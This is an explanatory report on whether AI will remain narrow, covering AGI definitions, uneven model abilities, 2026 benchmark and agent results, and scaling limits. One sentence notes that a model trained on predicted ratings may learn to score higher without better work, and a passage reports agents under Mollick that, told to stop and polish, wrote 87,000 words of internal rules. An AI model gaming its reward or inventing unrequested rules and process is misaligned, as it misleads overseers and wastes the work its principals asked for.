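# Whether AI will stay narrow, and the dangers if it does

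## What narrow and general mean, and the ways AI could stay narrow

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or proving a theorem. For most of its history the field produced narrow AI, meaning systems that perform well on one kind of task, or a few, but cannot apply that skill to others. The best chess programs, for example, beat every human player but cannot read a contract. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches capable people across most intellectual tasks. Several large companies are trying to build one, but they might fail, their customers might want something more modest, or governments might stop them. AI would then stay narrow in practice. That would remove some dangers but leave others, since a narrow system can still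 help someone design a weapon.

The systems at issue today are general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers make them. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network (layers of simple connected units, with an adjustable strength on each connection) billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the network is trained to predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly after each wrong guess. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Post-training then prepares the model for use, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which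 the model attempts a task and a score makes whatever it did more or less likely next time. Human raters can supply the score, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or the answer to a sum is right. Most of these models' breadth comes from pre-training, while verifiable rewards add depth, mainly in subjects like mathematics and programming where somebody can write such a check.

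### What counts as general

The term AGI has had more than one meaning from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that rival the brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. The book's definition required "autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so it depended on how independently a machine acts as well as how much it can do.

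*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates a system separately on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th; a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. A general system must reach a level on most tasks to earn that rating. In September 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was still Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging AGI. They rated Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go, as Virtuoso Narrow AI.

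Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks a system must be tested on or what share it must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and probably short of 100%. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the system's level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. The framework also has only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, lists them alongside DeepMind's two. Having more levels is more useful for judging whether AI is staying narrow, because under a two-level scheme a system could broaden for years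 and still be classed as narrow.

DeepMind's newer proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the single rating with a profile of ten mental faculties, among them memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It compares a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks that most people manage. The comparison group has also changed, from people skilled at the task in the 2023 levels to people in general in the 2026 profile, which is an easier standard for many tasks.

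In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their tests from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and a system must score 100% to qualify as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep what it learns from recent experience. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores are out of date. Under this scoring, a system with perfect marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90% and fall short of AGI, however much of the world's work it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this,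 and say that they are measuring human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a higher bar than matching people, and Morris and colleagues place it near their Virtuoso level. The definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. It also requires autonomy, so a brilliant system that only answered questions would not qualify. Morris and colleagues add that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, which law or caution might prevent even where the ability exists. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite a cruder economic test from a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion of profit. They conclude that the term has no precise meaning and mostly serves those who sell it.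 Their complaint is fair against the profit test, because a company could earn that much from a narrow product, but it is much weaker against the 2025 psychological definition, which anyone can apply by hand.

Because of these differences, people judge the same machine differently. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI made no official claim (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). In the same month, Musser collected researchers' views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which were clumsy but open-ended. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, but faster. Joscha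 Bach, another early figure in the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading. All three could hold these views without disputing any test score.

Forecasts also depend on the definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey of AI researchers. The median date the researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Below, AGI means AI that matches capable people across most intellectual tasks, unless a source defines it otherwise. This definition is close to DeepMind's Competent level and does not specify whether the AI is deployed or works independently.

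### Ability, use and autonomy

That 69-year gap exists because being able to do a job is different from being given it. Breadth of ability is the range of tasks a system can do to some standard. Breadth of use is the range of tasks people assign to it. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding the next step. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool a person fully controls to a fully autonomous agent. They note that someone might build an AGI and choose not to let it run on its own. Four kinds of system show how independently these three properties vary.

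| System | Breadth of ability | Breadth of use | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | Narrow | Low |
| Game-playing program | Narrow | Narrow | High inside the game |
| Customer-service chatbot built on a general model | Broad in the model | Narrow | Low |
| General model working as an agent | Broad | Broad | High |

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Morris and colleagues class it as Superhuman Narrow because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. The *International AI Safety Report*, however, lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to related problems like finding where a drug molecule binds. Both labels are accurate, but they are relative to different ranges of tasks. AlphaFold 3 counts as narrow here because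 everything it does falls within one area of biology, a small part of all intellectual work. It is also tool AI, meaning AI that answers questions or performs bounded tasks on request and pursues no goals of its own.

A game-playing program such as AlphaZero is just as narrow and far more independent. It chooses every move to try to win, responds to its opponent and needs no approval. Its independence is harmless because it acts only on a board, but narrow, independent systems exist outside games too. On DeepMind's scheme, a car that drove itself everywhere would be a narrow system at the Virtuoso or Superhuman level. Narrow AI need not be under close human control, though people sometimes assume it is.

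A customer-service chatbot can be hard to classify as narrow or general. A company may build one by adding instructions and filters to another company's general model, so that it discusses only refunds. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product, with its instructions and tools, partly because outsiders often cannot isolate the model inside. Tested that way, the chatbot would look narrow. Yet the underlying model can still draft a will or debug a program, and the company running the chatbot could make those abilities available by rewriting the instructions. The phrase "narrow in practice" covers such cases, where a system has broad abilities but is reliable at, or used for, only a limited set of tasks.

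An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, using tools and reacting to results. Developers make one by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives a general model a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets it repeatedly plan, act and check the outcome. Fried reports that in OpenAI's demonstration of Astra, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. An agent can use the same model as a product that answers questions about refunds, and turning that product into an agent takes software and permissions but no scientific advance.

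### Three ways AI could stay narrow

AI might stay in narrow use because developers can't make it much more capable. The best systems would reach a plateau, a period of years in which their abilities hardly grow, before they could do most intellectual work dependably. Developers could run short of data, chips or money, or current methods could reach their limits. The *International AI Safety Report* includes stagnation among four scenarios for 2030 that it takes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

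AI could also stay narrow in use, though not in ability, if nobody needs it to do more. General models would keep improving, but businesses would buy them for bounded jobs because a specialised product would be cheaper, easier to check or easier to insure. Eric Drexler's picture of "AI services", in which many task-performing systems take the place of one general agent, is one version of this.

People might also choose to limit AI. A law, a treaty or a policy shared among companies could cap the size of training runs, forbid certain uses, or require a person to approve each consequential step. These limits can apply to any of the three properties, and an agreement that restricts one may not restrict the others. For instance, a rule against autonomous agents would still allow tool AI of unlimited ability.

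If Brockman is right about Astra, the first of these routes is already closed under his definition, and the other two remain open. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, AI would fall short of AGI for as long as models lacked durable memory. The causes can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. A company that cancels a large training run may have seen poor returns, lacked customers or feared a regulator, and it may not say which. The cause matters because it determines what could restart progress.

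### Pauses and stable outcomes

A stable outcome is one that persists despite ordinary pressures, such as competition or a new discovery. In a pause, progress also stops, but it resumes once one of those pressures arrives. The two can look identical for decades. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists 18 plateaus in eleven series of technological measurements, lasting from 5 to 53 years and 21 on average. The record height of structures, for example, stood still for 46 years from 1963 and then rose again. The list is rough, because its compiler, Jeffrey Heninger, picked out the plateaus by eye and some were still running when the data ended. It does show that a long standstill is weak evidence of a permanent one, and the cause of a standstill is a better guide to whether it will last than its length is.

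The speed of passenger aircraft, for example, levelled off around 1960. According to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, published in 2009, the Boeing 707 of the 1960s cruised at 525 knots, while airliners in 2009 cruised at between 480 and 510. Engineers knew how to go faster, and Concorde carried passengers at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But flying faster burns more fuel, and the large-fanned engines that airlines came to prefer are most efficient at somewhat lower speeds. Many countries also banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Boeing made a serious commercial attempt to raise speeds in 2001, when it proposed an airliner that would cruise just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower running costs, and the next year Boeing dropped the design for the slower aircraft that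 became the 787.

One of the constraints that has kept airliners slow is now weakening. In June 2026 the US aviation regulator proposed replacing its 1973 ban on overland supersonic flight with a noise standard (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). A presidential order calls for final standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). If supersonic airliners then return, the ban mattered more than it seemed. Fuel probably matters more, though, because the ban cannot explain why airliners fly slower than the 707, which never broke the sound barrier in service.

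If AI stays narrow because it cannot go further, a discovery could change that. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes how the airspeed record rose through a series of technologies, from propellers to several kinds of jet, each of which improved and then levelled off before the next replaced it. The series ended when another step would have cost more than anyone wanted to spend. A plateau in AI would be stable if it came from a physical limit, or if the next method were similarly expensive. If one method had simply been exhausted, the plateau would last until somebody found another, and nobody can predict when that would happen. Progress can both start and stop abruptly. AI Impacts reports that lasers raised the record for the brightest artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, after which the record did not change for 19 years.

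If demand is what keeps AI narrow, a change in prices or one company's success with a general system could end that. If an insurer halved its costs by giving a general agent the work of six specialised products, its competitors would have to copy it or explain to shareholders why they hadn't. The shift could take only months because many specialised products already contain general models, whereas faster aircraft took years to design and certify. Demand would keep AI narrow for long only if specialised systems stayed cheaper or more reliable as general ones improved.

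A choice not to proceed ends when the people bound by it change their minds, or when someone outside the agreement goes ahead and the rest follow. The American ban on supersonic flight lasted more than half a century, but fuel costs also discouraged such flights, and few companies stood to gain much by breaking the ban. A limit on AI would have to restrain developers who expect very large profits from crossing it. Delay could also make the eventual step bigger if chips and research ideas kept accumulating while the limit was in force.

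## Why general systems remain uneven in what they can do

A general model can perform like an expert on one task and fail at another that people find no harder. Researchers often call this uneven ability jaggedness, and it is the main technical reason to think that AI could stay narrow in practice. Better training should close the gaps if they come from the way developers have trained models so far, but if the method itself causes them, models could keep improving for years and still need a person to finish most jobs.

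### How training creates the gaps

Pre-training leaves a model stronger in the subjects that its training examples cover more fully. *Jagged Intelligence*, an anonymous set of notes on the views of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives chess as an example. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy attributes most of the improvement to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data, rather than to scale.

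Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then widens the differences. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model might write 64 solutions, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, the training software subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and adjusts the network in proportion to the difference. Solutions that beat the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. When the model always succeeds or always fails, every reward equals the average, so the variance is zero and the software makes no adjustment. Training therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

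Mathematics and programming suit this method because each check takes little computing and developers can run millions of them. Long projects suit it badly because errors accumulate, each attempt may take hours, and a single score at the end does not identify the step that went wrong. A model that gets each step of a 100-step project right 99% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, will finish without an error in about 37% of attempts. At 95% per step, it will do so in less than 1% of attempts.

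There is hardly any automatic check for taste and judgement. No program can measure whether a course is a pleasure to take or whether a research question deserves a year's work. Developers can pay people to rate answers, but raters are slow and often disagree. Developers can also train a second model to predict the ratings, but the first model may then learn to get higher predicted ratings without doing better work, for example by writing longer answers.

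The tests researchers build also influence where the effort goes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang et al., 2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 tests of AI agents onto 1,016 occupations. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, reports that the tests cover only a narrow part of economically valuable work, so agents may not be improving across all of it.

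New training tasks could extend the method to neglected fields. According to *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a paper on training agents, the supply of good tasks limits training for real-world work more than the model does. The project started with a few dozen hand-prepared tasks, then used some agents to construct new tasks and others to verify them. If this works widely, the number of fields with automatic checks could grow quickly. It would help less with taste, because the verifying agents would need the judgement the training is meant to teach.

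### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model small enough to show one cause of uneven ability from start to finish. The model learned the 15 puzzle, in which a player puts 15 numbered tiles in order on a four-by-four grid by sliding them into the one empty square.

Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end. The first 16 symbols list the starting board, and each later symbol gives the tile that moves next. A conventional algorithm, which Bhatia calls the teacher, solved a million random boards to supply the training sentences. Bhatia then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on these sentences alone to predict the next symbol.

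Before training, the model played at random and most of its moves were impossible. Afterwards, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 boards it had never seen. It solved 2,998 of them, and on 2,996 it made exactly the moves the teacher would have made. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the training set covered about 0.00001% of them.

Bhatia next tried a board that was one move away from the solution. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

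The training data explains the failure. Most random boards need at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set with a million starting boards would probably include none that close. Nearly solved boards do occur towards the end of every training sentence, but only after a long run of moves. The model had learned to continue the teacher's sentences, but apparently had not learned the goal of the game in a form it could apply to an unusual start.

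The near-perfect test score did not reveal this problem because a random sample of 3,000 boards has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one of these easy boards. Bhatia could have repeated the test many times without noticing it.

Large models train on far more varied material than Bhatia's model, and many also learn by reinforcement, whereas it only imitated. Adding easy boards to its training data would probably fix the failure. But Bhatia could find the gap easily because researchers have counted every arrangement of the puzzle by its distance from the solution. Nobody has a comparable count of the situations that come up in accounting or teaching, so the developer of a large model may learn of a gap only when a customer runs into it.

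### The peaks and gaps of late 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 show how much models can do when a computer can check the answer. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

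The Navier–Stokes and Exponential Time results came with proofs that software can check line by line, and verifiable rewards depend on such checks. But these checks do not reward choosing a promising approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, the agents did not choose the approach by themselves, and the result is weaker evidence of mathematical judgement than of skill in carrying out a proof.

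Programming has automatic checks too, but agents' results there are less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks at the company without human help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. They may do worse at serving code because it must work across a large system under heavy load, where a quick test can miss important faults.

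OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in success since March does not measure ability alone. If they learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, success would rise even with the same model. If they started handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every agent the same 48 tasks in computer science research. Its developers delete a paper's main contribution from the accompanying code, ask an agent to replace it, and use the deleted code as the standard to meet. The best agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, passes 58% of its runs, and on 16 of the tasks no agent passes. Rankings also vary by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra has a record score of 170 on an index of mathematics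 tests but scores 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

#### Mollick's tests of taste and judgement

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This standard is higher than matching capable people, but it leaves out physical work and dealing with others. Mollick considers the model "almost" AGI by this definition.

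In one test, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to light its keys and read its knob, and wrote six working games on the first try. In another, he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick says the plan would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the business started, partly because he worried that it would give customers poor value for their money, so the test shows that the model can plan a business but not that it can run one.

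The weaknesses were clearest when Mollick asked Fable for a website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was good, and Mollick found no major errors. He had asked for something fun, but the first version was a dreary 15-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

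凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tests, describes agents failing to stop at the right point. A team of agents under Fable built 328 virtual 3D worlds of mixed quality in two days. When Mollick told them to stop making new worlds and polish the ones they had, they set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

Mollick ran these trials alone, setting the tasks and judging the results. He wonders whether the Auden site showed poor taste or only that he had not said what he wanted. A human designer might also have needed a second meeting. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the training method, since a program can check a game's code but not whether a lesson is dull.

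#### The Berkeley study of job tasks

In July, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported that AI models had scored below 25% on job tasks in a study from the University of California, Berkeley. The study, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), introduces Agents' Last Exam, a test with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work. More than 250 professionals helped develop the test from projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Sun and colleagues released only about 10% of the tasks publicly, to make it harder for developers to train on the answers.

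Each agent works for up to five hours on a remote computer with the software the task requires. In most cases, a program then compares the agent's files with an expert's reference. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to earn any credit. For instance, if the instructions for a cutting machine would cause a collision, the agent scores zero however good the rest of its work is.

The headline figure is the share of tasks that earned full marks. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, earned full marks on 24% of the 152 public tasks. In the easiest of three groups, it earned full marks on 38% of tasks but averaged 65 out of 100, so it often did much of a task but got something wrong. It completed none of the tasks in the hardest group. Scores also varied by field, with two leading models averaging roughly 55 to 85 in the strongest fields, which included computational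 mathematics, and below 25 in education.

Sun and colleagues accept only tasks with a checkable result, so their study provides little evidence about taste. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters but accept one to copy an existing game exactly. The scores also don't show how often a second professional would match the expert's reference. Most failures came from a lack of professional knowledge. When the researchers classified one agent's failures, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. Agents often improvised a script when a professional would have used specialised software.

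The results have already changed. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on 30.6% of the same 152 tasks, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a later version with 122 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the change of tasks could account for part of the increase from 30.6% to 45.9%.

Other tests of professional work give very different numbers. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% in banking, law and consulting. The same model leads Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 tax assignments, with only 10.8%, partly because an attempt must satisfy 95% of the marking criteria to pass. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% across fields such as chip design and trading. The companies behind these tests choose the tasks and pass marks, and a very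 easy test would be useless for comparing models. These percentages therefore don't estimate the share of a profession's work that AI can do.

The evidence suggests that general systems can often do part of a job well but seldom complete it dependably. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* describes a test of work that clients might pay for, on which the best agent in mid-2026 scored 4.17%. It gives the example of an attractive window design that no client would buy because its dimensions were wrong.

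### The argument that current methods have a ceiling

A growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end, The Decoder reports. François Chollet (creator of the ARC reasoning tests), Melanie Mitchell (Santa Fe Institute) and Ilya Sutskever (co-founder of OpenAI) have each contributed part of the argument. Their combined argument is that a system that could take over most intellectual work would have to keep learning on the job, pick up new skills from little experience, and apply what it learned in one field to another. According to this argument, current models do all three badly, and more training of the same kind adds skills without improving the ability to acquire them, so current methods will reach a ceiling below general competence.

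#### Learning on the job

Sutskever made the point about continued learning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People start a job without most of the knowledge it requires and learn it as they work. But a language model's connections normally stay fixed after its developer releases it, so even years of work at a company don't change its network.

The reply is that a model can learn without changing its connections, by keeping notes and rereading them. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the ARC tests, puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), a Chinese account of Astra's release, reports that scores rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in half a year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep.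 An October EconoTimes report explains that the 99.9% score came from a separate set-up with an adapter for the provider's system. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 did better on the test when the software retained the model's reasoning and condensed older material.

Some of what looked like an inability to learn was a limitation of the software around the model. Even the lower score is a very large improvement. But a game is short, and notes that are good enough for one may not replace months of experience with one employer's habits and exceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage in 2025, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that newer models have gained that ability.

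#### Learning from little experience

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to do almost any task well. Sutskever illustrated the same idea with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks current models resemble the first.

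Inefficient learning makes a skill more expensive to acquire, but no less real. Training a person produces one skilled worker, whereas a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies, so spending the equivalent of 10,000 hours on tax law could be a bargain. This argument is weaker for rare work. If only a few dozen people have ever done a job, there may be too few examples to learn from and too few customers to repay the cost of training.

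#### Carrying skills across fields

Bhatia's puzzle illustrates the problem of transfer, since a model that handled difficult boards could not handle trivial ones. Mitchell adds that people may overestimate what a model has learned. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and proposes borrowing methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. The discussion cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He was responding to unconscious cues from his questioners, and failed when they did not know the answer. A model could similarly pass a test by using a pattern that is absent from real work.

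Developers may not need skills to transfer much between fields. Most paid work falls into a finite number of occupations, and training could cover them one by one, with agents helping to create the tasks. The progress on Agents' Last Exam is consistent with this. *Messier* (2026) collects results from many agent tests and also finds improvement between 2024 and 2026 in all five groups of tests, though at different rates. But work varies a great deal within an occupation. Two accountants may spend their days on different exceptions, and the work changes as laws and products do. Training field by field could cover the common part of most jobs and still leave people to deal with the rest.

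*On Jaggedness* gives a reason to expect that AI will match people in taste and judgement too. AI has already matched them at recognising faces, producing language and understanding social situations, all of which evolution presumably favoured, and scientific intuition may have similar origins. However, this comparison leaves out the training data. Developers had billions of faces and sentences to train models on, but records of good scientific judgement are scarce, and it can take decades to find out which judgements were good.

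#### Gaps that have closed

Past gaps have often closed within a year or two. When OpenAI described GPT-5's early contributions to science, it warned that the model could invent citations and plausible but false proofs, and that expert oversight remained essential. A year later, its AI was settling famous problems with proofs that a computer could check. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) reported that an earlier Fable model, which Anthropic released in June, was better at every task he tried.

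But not every new model improves at everything. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scores 61 on a broad index of intelligence, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra set records in mathematics. Earlier gaps in ability have closed, which is good evidence against predictions that a specific task will stay out of reach. It is weaker evidence that models will eventually have no gaps, because people keep finding new ones as they give models harder work.

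In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argue that AGI has already arrived. They reason that no person is perfect or masters every field, yet people count as generally intelligent, so it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. This is a reasonable objection to definitions that require perfection in every field. But it does not help an employer whose agent fails a quarter of its assignments, and a model could meet the essay's standard while remaining narrow in practice.

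### What would show that the gaps will last

Rising average scores don't show whether skills transfer between fields, because a developer that trains a model on one field after another will raise its average either way. Scores in fields that developers have neglected would be more informative. Wang and colleagues' map of occupations could help identify those fields, and keeping the test tasks private would prevent developers from training on them directly. If scores there rose about as fast as in programming, skills would be transferring. If scores in education stayed near the bottom until somebody wrote training tasks for it and then jumped, any given gap might be temporary, but models would remain weak in fields for which nobody had written such tasks.

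Researchers could also measure how much practice successive models need to reach the same standard in a new skill. Chollet's and Sutskever's arguments imply that scaling up current methods will not reduce the practice needed by much, so a steep and steady fall would count against them. To test continued learning, an employer could keep one agent in the same job for six months, without retraining by its developer, and compare its errors with those of a new employee. People usually stop repeating a mistake after a few corrections. An agent that still repeated a corrected mistake in the sixth month would support the case for a ceiling, especially if better note-taking software made no difference.

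Judgement is harder to test, but Mollick's experience suggests a way to do it. Researchers could ask a model what is wrong with its own work before giving it any feedback, then compare its answer with criticism from experts who do not know who produced the work. A model that found the same faults could revise the work until it was good, but one that needed a person to point them out each time would still depend on that person's taste, however quickly it made the corrections.

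If AI systems keep failing such tests, that would be evidence only about current methods. Sutskever thinks that new methods can produce systems that learn as well as people do, and he founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, to look for them.

The practical effect of uneven ability also depends on whether anyone can predict the failures. If an agent completes 46% of its tasks and nobody knows in advance which ones, a person has to check all of them. If the agent could reliably flag the doubtful ones, the person could check only those. Bhatia's model would not have helped, because it assigned more than 97% confidence to its first wrong moves.

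## Whether data, computing power, money and research effort will run short

Developers have closed many gaps in AI's abilities by training larger models on more data with more computing power (compute). The compute behind the leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and the data has grown 2.6-fold a year, according to Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD. Growth this fast cannot continue indefinitely. If an essential input ran short in the next few years, AI could plateau while its gaps were still wide enough to keep it narrow in practice.

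### What more computing power buys

A scaling law is a measured regularity that relates a model's error to the compute, data and size used in training. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next word, so it is lower when the model gives more probability to the word that actually follows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, provided that the developer also enlarges the network and supplies enough text:

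error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

If error is proportional to compute^(−0.05), ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 11% again, leaving about 79% of the original. Halving the error would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Researchers have since revised this formula, but developers still have to multiply their compute, rather than add a fixed amount, for each further improvement.

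A model's error can fall steadily while its usefulness rises unevenly. In a job with 50 steps, halving the chance of a mistake at each step from 10% to 5% raises the chance of a faultless result only from 0.5% to 8%, which few customers would notice. Two more halvings raise it to 28% and then to 53%. The model could therefore seem useless for years and then become useful quickly. Error can also fall without making the model much more useful. It is an average over every word, so it may fall because the model has learned more obscure names, which help hardly anyone with a job.

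Hobbs and colleagues treat scaling laws as trends in past data. Theory partly explains them, but it doesn't guarantee that the next increase in scale will be worth paying for. The *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that larger initial training runs were still improving models, though a growing share of the improvement came from later stages of training.

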